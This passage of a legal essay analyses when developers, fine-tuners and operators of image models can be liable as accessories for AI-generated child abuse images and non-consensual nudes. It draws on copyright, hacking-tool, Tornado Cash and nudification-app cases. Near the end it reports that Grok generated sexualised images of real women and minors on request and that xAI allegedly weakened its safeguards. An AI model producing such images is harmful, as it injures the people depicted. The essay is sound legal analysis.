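A prosecutor could argue that a developer who keeps the file on its own website continues to supply it, or that failing to withdraw it is a criminal omission. An omission counts only if the person had a legal duty to prevent the result. Both arguments are weaker against a researcher whose model is in someone else's archive. The user receives the help when downloading the model, but the provider's state of mind then should matter only if she was still supplying the model or had a duty to withdraw it.

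### Are hosted models legally safer?

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise providers to host their models instead of releasing them for download, so that they keep control over how people use them.

Following the advice could increase an operator's legal risk, because an operator who can read requests may learn exactly what a particular user is planning, and this knowledge can turn neutral help into aiding. A developer of downloadable weights never sees users' requests. The Cyberbunker operators could have inspected their customers' servers but, as far as the trial court could establish, never did, and their ignorance helped them avoid conviction for aiding thousands of drug deals. According to the study, experienced providers may know about misuse anyway. However, such general knowledge is much less incriminating than having read a specific user's request.

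Hosting is therefore safer only for an operator who uses the control it gives her. Screening requests and blocking people who ask for CSAM is strong evidence that she did not accept the risk. But if she sees such a request and lets it through, she is in a worse position than almost any developer of downloadable weights. Deliberately not looking may prevent a conviction for aiding, but it is still risky, since the BGH denied Cyberbunker the legal protection for hosts because its operators had designed the business to shelter crime.

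The advice is sound for preventing abuse, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. It is less reliable for predicting who will be convicted, particularly when one company controls every stage. In *KI ohne Verantwortung?*, Beck and Nussbaum (2026) discuss Grok, an AI tool built into the social network X that within days produced and spread sexualised deepfakes of real women and minors on a large scale. They ask how far criminal law reaches when a single platform designs the tool, generates the pictures and distributes them. Such an operator has plenty of control, but it is closer to the crime than someone who published a file.

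### Providers and users abroad

Under section 9 of the *Criminal Code*, an aider commits the offence both where he acts and where the main offence takes place. If a user in Munich makes CSAM with a model from California, German law therefore also applies to the Californian developer.

German law also applies to help given in Germany, even if the user's conduct is lawful where it takes place. A fine-tuner in Berlin who deliberately helps a man in Chicago obtain obscene AI-generated images of fictional children might be guilty, even though the US Constitution may protect the man's possession of them in his home.

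Germany claims jurisdiction over some CSAM offences wherever they are committed. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that German authorities could possibly prosecute any provider, even if no German was involved and everything happened abroad. This conclusion is broader than the German Criminal Code supports, because section 6 covers the offences in subsections (1) and (2) of section 184b, which include distribution, but not those in subsection (3), which include possession. A foreigner abroad who generates wholly artificial pictures and keeps them to himself may well fall under subsection (3), and so outside section 6.

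German law could still apply under section 7, for example if the offender is German, but generally only if the act is also a crime where it took place. Even where the code applies, German prosecutors would usually need another country's help to bring a foreign developer to trial.

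## Dual-use software and foreseeable misuse

English, American and German law all make a supplier's guilt depend on his state of mind. Suppliers rarely write down what they think about crime, so prosecutors look for evidence in the tool and in how people use it. This evidence is hard to interpret for dual-use software, which has both lawful and criminal uses. A critic who calls an image model "a tool for abuse" might mean that a user could commit a crime with it, that many users do, that its maker designed it for crime, or that its maker promoted it for crime. One of these claims can be true without the rest, and some are much stronger evidence of the maker's state of mind than others.

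### Capability, use, design and promotion

The table applies the four questions to a general image model and to a LoRA that a hobbyist made for undressing people in photographs.

| Question | General image model | Nudification LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Could a user commit a crime with it? | Yes | Yes, together with a base model |
| Do users often do so? | Many do, but probably a small share of all users | Probably most do, where making such pictures is a crime |
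| Did its maker design it for that? | Usually not | Very likely |
| Did its maker promote it for that? | Usually not | It depends on the description |

Capability is the easiest factor to establish, and it helps to satisfy the English requirement of an act capable of assisting crime. It is also the least informative factor, because ordinary tools such as kitchen knives can assist crime too.

Evidence of use is more helpful, though people often confuse the number of offenders with their share of all users. If a general model has a million users, of whom 0.1% make illegal pictures, and a nudification LoRA has 200 users, of whom 80% do, the general model has 1,000 criminal users and the LoRA has 160. A charity trying to reduce abuse might reasonably worry more about the general model. But the LoRA's maker has much more reason to expect any particular user to commit a crime, because that user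 is 800 times as likely to be an offender as a user of the general model. Nobody knows these figures for real open-weight models, because nobody can observe what people do on their own computers.

Design depends on the maker's choices, such as which training pictures he used and which features he added. The file alone may not show what it was designed for, because two people could train almost identical LoRAs on naked bodies, one to draw invented adults and the other to make fake nudes of his classmates. Messages and earlier versions of the file may then be better evidence than the weights.

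A developer's own promotion of a model is the most direct evidence of the developer's purpose. If a stranger recommends a general model for making fake nudes, that proves nothing about the developer's purpose unless the developer encouraged the stranger. A bland description doesn't prove innocence, since the uploader may have written it to stay within a site's rules.

### Copyright law, from video recorders to internet providers

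American judges have drawn these distinctions in copyright law for more than a century. The cases are civil, so a losing defendant may have to pay damages or obey an injunction but does not go to prison. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) traces the distinctions to a 1911 decision about a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. The film company argued that buyers could lawfully show the film in private. The Supreme Court still held it liable for public showings because it had advertised the film to theatres for that purpose.

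In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued Sony for contributory infringement, roughly the copyright counterpart of accessory liability, because viewers used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four, holding that a company may sell copying equipment that is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Many viewers recorded programmes to watch them later, which the majority considered lawful, and some copyright owners were happy for them to do so.

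*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies that gave away software for sharing files directly between users' computers. They had no central index and could not control the software once people had it, much as a developer cannot control published weights. An appeals court ruled that *Sony* protected them because the software had substantial lawful uses. The Supreme Court disagreed, explaining that *Sony* bars courts from presuming unlawful intent merely because someone distributes such a product, but does not protect a distributor when other evidence proves that intent.

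The other evidence in *Grokster* included both companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, a service that had closed after losing a copyright case. Neither company had tried to develop a filter, and both earned more from advertising as people used the software more. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough for liability without other evidence of intent.

#### *Cox v. Sony*

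On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement further. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices in two years about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step procedure that started with warnings. During those two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

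All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, and that knowing particular customers infringe is not enough. He wrote that a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

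Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have kept open a claim based on ordinary aiding and abetting. In their view, a court can sometimes infer intent when a person knows that a result is "substantially certain" and acts anyway. They still sided with Cox because a notice identified an internet connection but didn't show who in the household had used it.

Ochoa criticises the *Cox* majority for treating products and services alike. The maker of a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer after the sale, whereas an internet provider has a continuing relationship with the customer that it can end. A base developer and an app operator differ in the same way, because the operator can refuse a customer's next request. That is a good reason to be cautious about applying *Cox* to a company that runs an image model for its users.

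Under the *Cox* test, publishing a general image model neither induces unlawful use nor counts as tailoring the model to it. An uploader who advertises a LoRA for undressing strangers induces the unlawful use. If he says nothing about how to use it, the result depends on whether the LoRA has substantial lawful uses. He might argue that adults can use it on pictures of themselves or of consenting partners. *Sony* requires only that a product be capable of substantial lawful uses, so the argument isn't hopeless, but a court may doubt that these uses are commercially significant.

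#### What carries over to crime

This approach to evidence carries over well to American accessory cases, where a prosecutor also has to prove more than general knowledge of misuse, as Mexico's failed lawsuit against gun makers showed. Promotion and specialised design are obvious places to look for that further evidence.

The copyright rules themselves do not carry over to criminal law. The *Cox* majority was reluctant to extend liability because the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. That reason does not apply here, because Congress has expressly made it a crime to aid and abet federal offences. Criminal law also has no safe harbour for products with substantial lawful uses. A shopkeeper who sells a hammer because he wants the buyer to kill someone with it can be an accessory to murder, even though hammers have many lawful uses.

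English law departs further from *Cox*. A provider may be guilty under section 45 or 46 if it keeps supplying a particular customer while firmly believing that he will use its service to make CSAM, even if it does not intend him to offend. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make lawsuits against the makers of AI tools harder to win, but it is discussing copyright claims.

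### Winny

Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, wrote a file-sharing program called Winny and offered it on his website. Japanese police arrested him in May 2004 on suspicion of assisting copyright infringement. The Japan Times' *Absurd arrest rectified* (2011) recounts that a Kyoto court fined him ¥1.5 million for helping two users make films and other files available illegally. The court found that he had kept offering Winny although he knew people were using it for illegal copying. According to Shimada (2012), in *Noticeable Judicial Precedent (Criminal Law)*, the charge also relied on his releasing an improved version, Winny 2, with that knowledge.

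An appeals court acquitted the developer of Winny, a file-sharing program, in 2009 because he had not encouraged people to use it mainly for infringement. The Supreme Court of Japan upheld the acquittal by four votes to one in *2009 (A) 1900* (2011), but considered the appeals court's test too narrow. Under the Supreme Court's test, a distributor can be guilty without encouraging anyone. It is enough that he knows someone is about to commit a specific infringement and accepts this, or that he recognises and accepts that more than an exceptional few of the people who obtain the software are highly likely to infringe with it.

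The majority thought that Winny's users did present such a risk. About 40% of the files on the network appeared to be copyrighted works shared without permission. But Kaneko had asked users not to exchange illegal files, and the majority was not satisfied that he had recognised how widespread infringement was likely to be. It therefore concluded that he lacked the necessary intention. The dissenting judge thought the evidence proved that he had it.

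This test handles anonymous downloads sensibly because it depends mainly on the proportion of users who offend. A developer with 1,000 criminal users among a million may be certain that somebody will commit a crime, but those users are an exceptional few. The maker of a nudification LoRA could not say that about his users who offend, and would find it hard to persuade a judge that he was unaware of how common they were. The ruling also treats a warning to users as evidence in the distributor's favour. The German experts who studied image models took nearly the opposite view of a clause forbidding CSAM, but the Japanese approach is more convincing, at least when the warning is sincere.

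### Hacking tools

Security testers use many of the same programs as criminals, because the best way to find out whether an intruder could break into a network is to try. An international treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, therefore requires countries to prohibit a narrower class of programs, those "designed or adapted primarily" for committing certain computer offences (quoted in The Register, 2009).

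Germany implemented the treaty in section 202c of its Criminal Code, which covers programs whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data. People who worked with security software feared prosecution and challenged the provision before the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court declined to hear the complaints because the complainants faced no real risk of conviction. Most of their programs fell outside the provision. They also handled some malicious programs, but they did so for testing and therefore lacked the necessary intent.

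The decision distinguishes programs designed for crime from those merely suitable for it. *Das BVerfG und § 202c StGB*, a set of slides from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, quotes the main passage. A program qualifies only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it for these offences, and if that intention has shown itself objectively, for example in the program's form or in marketing that clearly aims at illegal use.

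Section 202c does not apply to image models, but the word "modified" would matter in any similar rule that did. Someone can fine-tune a lawful base model into a tool for crime, and the court's reasoning would then apply to the fine-tuned version but not to the original.

In 2017, Taylor Huddleston, a programmer from Arkansas, pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended people to use his program, NanoCore, maliciously. NanoCore let users control another computer over the internet, and technical support staff use similar programs every day. It could also collect passwords and secretly switch on a webcam, and Huddleston sold it on a forum popular with hackers. He had initially said that he made it for honest users and had disabled the copies of customers he caught hacking. A federal judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison in 2018.

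Because NanoCore's developer pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether the software's features and his choice of online forum proved his intent without his admission. Together they would have been strong evidence, but the features alone would have been much weaker, since a company might want to recover a forgotten password or watch its premises through a camera.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixing program. Users pay coins into a shared pool from one address and withdraw them to another, which hides the link between the two addresses on the public ledger. Some people use it for ordinary financial privacy, and others use it to launder stolen money. Two of its three founders have stood trial, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States.

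#### Alexey Pertsev

A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The Dutch judiciary's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (de Rechtspraak, 2024), refers to at least $1.2 billion from 36 thefts. Pertsev belonged to chat groups whose members discussed these thefts and the arrival of stolen coins in Tornado Cash. When victims and investigators contacted him, he replied that he couldn't do anything, but he kept working on the program and made its users harder to trace.

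Pertsev said that he had wanted to protect privacy and had no technical means of preventing abuse. The judges replied that he should have built in a way to prevent it. Heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash* quotes the judgment's point that the program's main components were unalterable only because its designers had made them that way. According to a translation published by Blockworks, the court found that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that criminals would deposit stolen money, which is close to conditional intent in German law.

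The court went further and treated Pertsev as a perpetrator rather than a helper. It reasoned that Tornado Cash itself carried out the concealment and that its designers were responsible for what it did. If judges applied this reasoning to image models, a developer could be guilty of making every illegal picture its model produced.

Treating the distributor of an image model as the perpetrator would be a mistake, because the user decides whom to depict and runs the program on his own computer. In the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, compares the ruling against him to blaming a carmaker for a getaway car. Her comparison is persuasive against treating Pertsev as a perpetrator, but less so against the finding that he accepted the risk, because he followed the criminal use of his software in chat groups while he kept improving it, which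 carmakers do not normally do.

*Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak*, on the Dutch criminal-law site BijzonderStrafrecht.nl, summarises another criticism, that the judgment does not adequately explain how specific a developer's knowledge must be or when he must have it. Pertsev has appealed. In mid-2026 the court had not set a hearing date, and his supporters hoped for one in 2027.

#### Roman Storm

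In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. At trial, prosecutors pursued the form of this offence in which a business transmits money it knows comes from crime. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that a second trial on those charges will begin on 26 April 2027 and his motion for acquittal was still pending in August 2026.

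According to Okoth (2026), in *DOJ Fires Back at Roman Storm's Supreme Court Defense*, prosecutors allege that Storm knew about the specific major crimes that produced at least 37% of the money passing through Tornado Cash, not only that some users were criminals. Of the money hackers stole from the Ronin network, $449 million went through the service in 1,751 transactions. Prosecutors allege that Storm expected these transactions before they began.

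Storm's lawyers have cited *Cox*. Prosecutors reply that *Cox* is a civil copyright case and that the company made a real effort to stop infringement, whereas Storm's precautions were "window dressing". They are right that *Cox* does not govern a criminal charge. But the comparison of precautions is only limited evidence against Storm, because he had no regulatory duty to check his users' identities. The Rage quotes the trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, as "troubled" by the idea of convicting him for not doing so.

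Failla raised a more useful question at a 2026 hearing. The prosecution relied on a March 2022 update that gave users more anonymity. Baydakova reports in *No Acquittal For Storm Today* that Failla asked whether the government was saying that Storm had designed the improvements to help criminals or that they had merely had that effect. She doubted that there was evidence of such a design. The prosecutor later repeated that the added anonymity "was very helpful to criminals", which describes an effect, not a purpose. Earlier in the hearing, Failla had asked whether merely keeping the service running was a crime, and the prosecutor had argued that Storm could have made it "less hospitable" to criminals or walked away.

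The same question would arise if a developer improved an image model that people were abusing. Sharper pictures and more accurate hands help all users, including offenders. An update that makes it easier to keep a real person's face while replacing her clothes is much more suspicious, particularly if users have been asking for help with fake nudes. The developer may know just as much about the abuse in both cases, but only the second update suggests that he wants to help the abusers.

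### The argument from foreseeability

Kamachee and colleagues argue that some developers of open-weight video models share responsibility for abuse because they could see it coming. They are writing about responsible conduct and policy, and do not claim that the developers committed crimes. Their argument has four premises:

- The history of image models showed how people would misuse open-weight video models.
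- Developers had methods of making that misuse harder.
- Some developers released capable models without using those methods effectively.
- The releases made it easier for people to produce abusive videos.

They conclude that these developers foreseeably contributed to harm that they could have reduced.

#### Was the misuse predictable?

There is strong historical evidence that misuse of image models is foreseeable. One month after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, researchers published a method for teaching an image model a person's appearance from three to five photographs. By September 2023, 34 services offering fake nudes were receiving more than 24 million visitors a month. Abuse using AI video also increased. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 13 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

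A company that released a video model in 2025 could hardly be surprised that people misused it. It is harder to argue that a company that released an image model in early 2022 could have foreseen misuse, although DeepNude had already shown the demand for fake nudes.

#### Would safeguards have helped?

The best evidence that filtering training data works comes from comparing the first version of Stable Diffusion with version 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022 after removing adult content from the data. Kamachee and colleagues searched a large model-sharing site and found 37,075 explicit models derived from the first version but only 186 from the second.

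Most of that difference arose because the second version was generally unpopular. For every 100 non-explicit models derived from each version, there were 49 explicit ones for the first and 20 for the second. Explicit models therefore made up about 33% of the first version's derivatives (49 out of 149) and 17% of the second's (20 out of 120). On this measure, filtering roughly halved the explicit share, a worthwhile reduction but much smaller than the original difference.

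Filtering may also have made the second version less popular. Users complained that it was bad at depicting nudity and celebrities and at imitating particular artists. If some of them abandoned it for that reason, the 17% figure understates the filter's effect. But Stability AI changed other things between the versions, so the comparison can't isolate that effect.

Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Wan family of video models, reported that it had filtered all their training data for explicit content. Wan nevertheless became the leading open model for explicit video. Alibaba gave few details about the filtering, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users trained the missing abilities back into the model.

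Developers can also try to remove an ability from a model after training. Most such methods are fragile, but one experimental technique withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on explicit pictures. Overall, the evidence supports the modest claim that safeguards would have deterred some users and slowed others down.

#### What did developers do?

Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences for ten popular families of open video models. Four reports mentioned filtering explicit material out of the training data, each in less than a paragraph. One described safeguards added after training, and another mentioned testing for explicit output. No report described a gradual release or any test of what the model could do after someone fine-tuned it for harmful purposes. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply.

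The licences are better evidence of what developers had in mind. Five of them mentioned non-consensual sexual imagery, yet the technical reports for four of those five model families mentioned none of the measures above. These four developers had evidently thought about the problem. But they may have taken precautions without describing them, and the researchers read only reports in English.

#### Did the releases contribute?

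Wan accounted for 40% of the hits for the ten model families in the explicit Reddit communities that the researchers searched, and 16% in the general ones. These figures show which models people discuss when they make explicit videos, but not how many of the videos are illegal, because the searches could not separate abuse from lawful pornography.

A developer might reply that abusers would have used another model anyway. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and compare the situation to online piracy. Determined people can always find pirated films, yet one analysis concluded that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Kamachee and colleagues expect small obstacles to matter for image models too, since many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers. The comparison is plausible for a teenager acting on impulse, but less so for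 a committed producer of CSAM.

The dispute matters less for criminal liability than for policy. Under English law, an accessory can be liable even if their help didn't change the outcome, so a developer can't escape liability merely by showing that the user had an alternative.

### From foresight to belief

Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish a criminal state of mind. A harm is usually called foreseeable when a reasonable person in the developer's position would have foreseen it. A developer who did not foresee such a harm was negligent, but the general offences of helping crime require more than negligence. If he did foresee it, that alone is not intention under section 44(2) of the English Act. A German court would also ask whether he accepted the result or trusted that it would not happen.

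Legislators can penalise carelessness directly. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make illegal deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. The claim is civil, and on the same facts, foreseeable harm alone would not make the developer criminally liable as an accessory.

A prosecutor's best reply is that a company that at first only foresees possible misuse can come to believe it will happen as evidence accumulates. For example, a company might release a model in January with no particular warning of abuse. In June a child-protection charity sends it records of 50 offenders who used the model to make CSAM, and the company's engineers confirm them. In September the company publishes an improved version with the same weakness. It may have been careless in January, but by September its managers would struggle to deny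 expecting more offenders to use the model.

This reply is sound but incomplete. English law requires belief at the time of the act, and the September release is a new act. The company could still argue that it had no belief about any particular downloader, or that it acted reasonably. In the United States, the 50 cases would prove knowledge but not intent.

The evidence must also concern what the defendant himself thought. A published study of Stable Diffusion doesn't prove that the managers of another company read it, or that they expected their own, better-filtered model to be abused in the same way. Kaneko was acquitted even though infringement on Winny was widespread and he knew about it, because most of the judges were not convinced that he had grasped its likely extent. Complaints addressed to the developer, internal test results and replies to users are therefore much better evidence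 than a general history of deepfakes.

Deliberately avoiding evidence of misuse may not protect a developer from liability. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can count as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager might meet both conditions if he cancels a safety test because he expects it to show that the model readily produces CSAM, but not if he never thought of running the test. Wilful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, so an American prosecutor would still have to prove that the manager intended to help users commit the crime.

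## Purpose shown by design and marketing: the cases against nudification apps

The makers of nudification tools have to tell customers what the tools do, so evidence of purpose should be easier to find for them than for anyone else in the supply chain. Since 2024 a city, two states, a social media company and several victims have sued such businesses, or the company behind a general chatbot that people also used to nudify images. Nearly all of these cases are civil, and few have led to a ruling on whether helping users was unlawful.

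### DeepNude

DeepNude, a program for making fake nudes, cost $50. According to Poynter (2019), it lasted about four days. Its makers withdrew it in 2019 after an article by Motherboard, a technology news site, drew attention to it. BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quotes the programmers' explanation: "The probability that people will misuse it is too high."

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who campaigns against image-based abuse, found this reasoning absurd. According to AFP (2019), she replied that the app's "INTENDED USE" was to indulge men's predatory fantasies. Her objection matters legally because a developer who foresees misuse of a general image model can still point to the model's many proper uses. DeepNude's programmers could have pointed only to the few people who might want a fake nude of themselves or of a willing partner, and demand from those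 people hardly explains why the app was made.

By the time the programmers withdrew the app, its code had spread across the internet. The code-sharing site GitHub removed several copies. It told Motherboard, in a report reproduced by Canal Meio, that it investigates complaints but does not proactively monitor uploads. Similar services appeared later. Ronson and Grewal describe a website launched in 2020 that promised to "make all men's dreams come true".

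Releasing source code is the closest early parallel to releasing weights, because the person who does it needs no customers and keeps no control over the code. If DeepNude's programmers released the code after writing their message, an English prosecutor today would show that message to a jury. But calling the probability of misuse "too high" falls slightly short of believing that somebody *will* offend, which sections 45 and 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 require. In 2019 the question would not have mattered for private fakes of adults, because making one was not yet a crime in England.

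### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites. The city attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) names five companies and five individuals, with addresses in the United States, England, Estonia, Spain and China.

The case is a civil suit, not a prosecution, under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". The word "unlawful" allows the city to sue over violations of other statutes, because the law treats those violations as unfair competition. The complaint cites California's privacy laws on sexual images, the state crime of distributing such images and a federal law that lets victims sue when such images are disclosed. For the six defendants whose sites allegedly accepted photographs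 of children, it also cites many state and federal offences concerning obscenity and CSAM.

For each of these laws, the complaint alleges that the defendants either broke it themselves or aided and abetted users who did. The city is therefore arguing accessory liability in a civil suit, where it only has to show that its allegations are more likely true than not. It needs both alternatives because nobody has settled whether the operator or the customer makes the picture. The sites generated the picture on their own machines and delivered it to the customer, so a court could treat the operator as the main offender or as the customer's helper.

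#### The evidence of purpose

The complaint relies heavily on the sites' own words. Several promised to show "anyone" or "anybody" naked, and one asked visitors, "Have someone to undress?" Another told men that they could get a woman's nudes without wasting time taking her on dates. These slogans imply that the woman has not agreed, and the last is hard to read any other way.

The advertisements also undermine the sites' terms of use. Many of the sites claimed to require consent from the person in the photograph, but according to the complaint they accepted any picture without checking. A prosecutor can show that a site did not mean its consent clause by putting it next to an advertisement that promises the opposite.

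The sites' design is further evidence of purpose. Some gave instructions on choosing photographs that would produce good results. One generated a blurred nude for free and charged the customer to reveal it, so it earned its money from customers who wanted to see a particular woman nude. The complaint also alleges that several operators failed to use available technology to detect children. This is weaker evidence of purpose, since American courts are reluctant to infer intent to help criminals from a failure to take precautions, as they were in Mexico's suit against the gun makers.

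#### Settlements and defaults

Briver, a New Mexico company, was the first defendant to settle. It agreed to pay $100,000, and a permanent injunction barred it from running nudification sites (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). The city had asked for $2,500 per violation, so the payment equals the penalty for 40 violations. According to the complaint, the defendants' sites together had received hundreds of millions of visits in a year.

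Richard Tang, an Illinois man identified in the complaint as the owner of another site, fought for longer. Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* reports that he claimed protection under the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from many claims over content that other people provide. The Section 230 argument looks weak for a nudification site, because the site itself creates the nudity from a customer's clothed photograph. Tang also settled, so no court decided the point.

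In February 2026, Chiu told Mantzarlis (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026) that his office had served eight defendants and expected default judgments against at least three of them. The office was still trying to serve a man in China. Eleven of the sites had shut down, at least in California.

A court can give a default judgment when the defendant never responds. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who also wrote about the Anderegg case, told Fortune (2024) that such a judgment could lead to orders against the companies that supply a site's domain name, hosting and payments, which would close the site even if its owner never appeared. But when the defendant is absent, nobody argues about what aiding and abetting means. San Francisco has removed websites without obtaining a contested ruling on the accessory theory in its complaint.

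#### Where the models came from

In several paragraphs about the sites' suppliers, the complaint says that developers released open image models, other people fine-tuned them to produce pornography, and versions designed for fake nudes "spawned" the websites. It adds that old versions keep circulating after developers introduce safeguards.

The city named no base developer or fine-tuner as a defendant, though it reserved the right to add up to 50 people whose names it did not know. The complaint describes the original releases fairly sympathetically, as attempts to encourage innovation that others "adapted and misused". It is harsher about the fine-tuned versions but does not identify anyone who made one.

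### ClothOff

In October 2025 a 17-year-old girl from New Jersey sued the business behind ClothOff, a nudification service. According to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, she says a classmate used it in 2023 to turn an Instagram photograph of her at the beach into a fake nude. The defendants are a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and a brother and sister from Minsk, Belarus, who, according to the complaint, developed the service.

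One legal theory is product liability, which makes suppliers pay for harm caused by defective products. *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (Mealey's, 2025) reports the central allegation, that the defendants offered a tool that could digitally undress nearly anyone but lacked the safeguards needed to prevent CSAM and non-consensual images. This claim is easier to prove than complicity in one respect, because a product can be dangerously designed even if its maker intends no harm.

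ClothOff has answered that using its service to create CSAM is "technically impossible" and that it blocks pictures of minors and of people who do not consent. The first claim conflicts with the girl's account. It is also hard to see how the service could block pictures of people who do not consent, since a photograph does not show whether the person in it has agreed to a fake nude. The service compared itself to Photoshop, which drew criticism when it was new. That comparison would suit the developer of a base model much better, because people use both Photoshop and base models for all kinds of pictures.

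The girl's lawyers also allege that several other nudification services run on ClothOff's software through an online connection. If they can prove this, the case would be a useful test of how far liability extends up the supply chain, because ClothOff would have supplied other app operators as well as individual users. However, ClothOff would still be generating the pictures itself.

No court appears to have ruled on these claims yet, and finding the defendants may be harder than proving that the product is defective. Lawyers in two suits investigated ClothOff, a well-known service, and named different owners. San Francisco's complaint alleges, without claiming certainty, that ClothOff belonged to a Florida company called Sol Ecom, while the New Jersey suit names the company in the British Virgin Islands.

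### CrushAI

Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited in Hong Kong in June 2025 over the company's advertising. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) identifies Joy Timeline as the business behind the CrushAI apps. Quartz reports that, according to Meta, Joy Timeline tried several times to get around its advertisement review after Meta had removed earlier advertisements. Researchers counted at least 8,010 advertisements related to CrushAI on Meta's apps in the first two weeks of January 2025. The outcome of the lawsuit does not appear to be public.

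A claim that an advertiser broke a platform's rules is relatively simple, because Meta doesn't have to find a victim or show that any picture was illegal. For the same reason, winning would establish little about criminal liability.

The advertisements could be more useful to a prosecutor than to Meta. Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) examined an app linked to CrushAI that Apple's and Google's stores described as a chatbot offering emotional support. Social media advertisements linked to the app offered fake nudes of real women. A maker who describes an app differently to app stores and to potential customers probably knows that the stores would remove it if they saw the customers' version. A company that ran thousands of advertisements in a fortnight also could not easily blame a careless employee.

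### Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions and makes all kinds of pictures, so its purpose is much less obvious than ClothOff's. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted, and it produced huge numbers of sexualised images. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that later investigations found the restrictions did not fully work.

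#### The American lawsuits

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X on 18 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her complaint. She had posted a picture of herself in a fur coat and hijab. Beneath it, other users asked Grok for explicit versions, and Grok allegedly posted versions showing her without her hijab and in bikinis and lingerie. She says that when she reported them, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

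If her account is right, the service both generated the pictures and displayed them to the public. That removes one difficulty in the cases against nudification apps, where it is uncertain whether delivering a picture to one customer counts as publishing it. The pictures may still fall outside the Take It Down Act, which covers nudity and sexual acts but not bikinis.

In another case, several women have sued xAI in a proposed class action, seeking to represent everyone in their position. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether xAI is liable. Another proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI further trains Grok on the abusive images Grok generates.

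In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice* (2026), a summary of reporting by the magazine Wired, the states allege that Grok's designers chose weak safeguards to attract users to a product lagging behind its rivals. The complaints cite safety instructions that told Grok to presume good faith and that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily refer to a minor. The states also say that tens of thousands of xAI's reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation were incomplete, and that it could not act on 90% of them.

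The instructions are the most interesting part of this evidence because somebody had to write them, whereas a missing filter can result from haste. If the states prove that xAI loosened its safeguards because it saw a market in sexualised pictures of real people, they will have shown that the choice was deliberate. The company could still answer that it wrote the instructions to stop Grok refusing innocent requests, such as one for a picture of a teenage girl playing football. Internal messages about why the company adopted the instructions would matter more than their wording.

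xAI has meanwhile tried to place responsibility on a user. 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026) reports that it sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children. The lawsuit lets the company argue that it does not tolerate such use. It also suggests that xAI can connect particular requests with a particular person, a capability that other plaintiffs may ask why it did not use sooner.

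#### The French investigation

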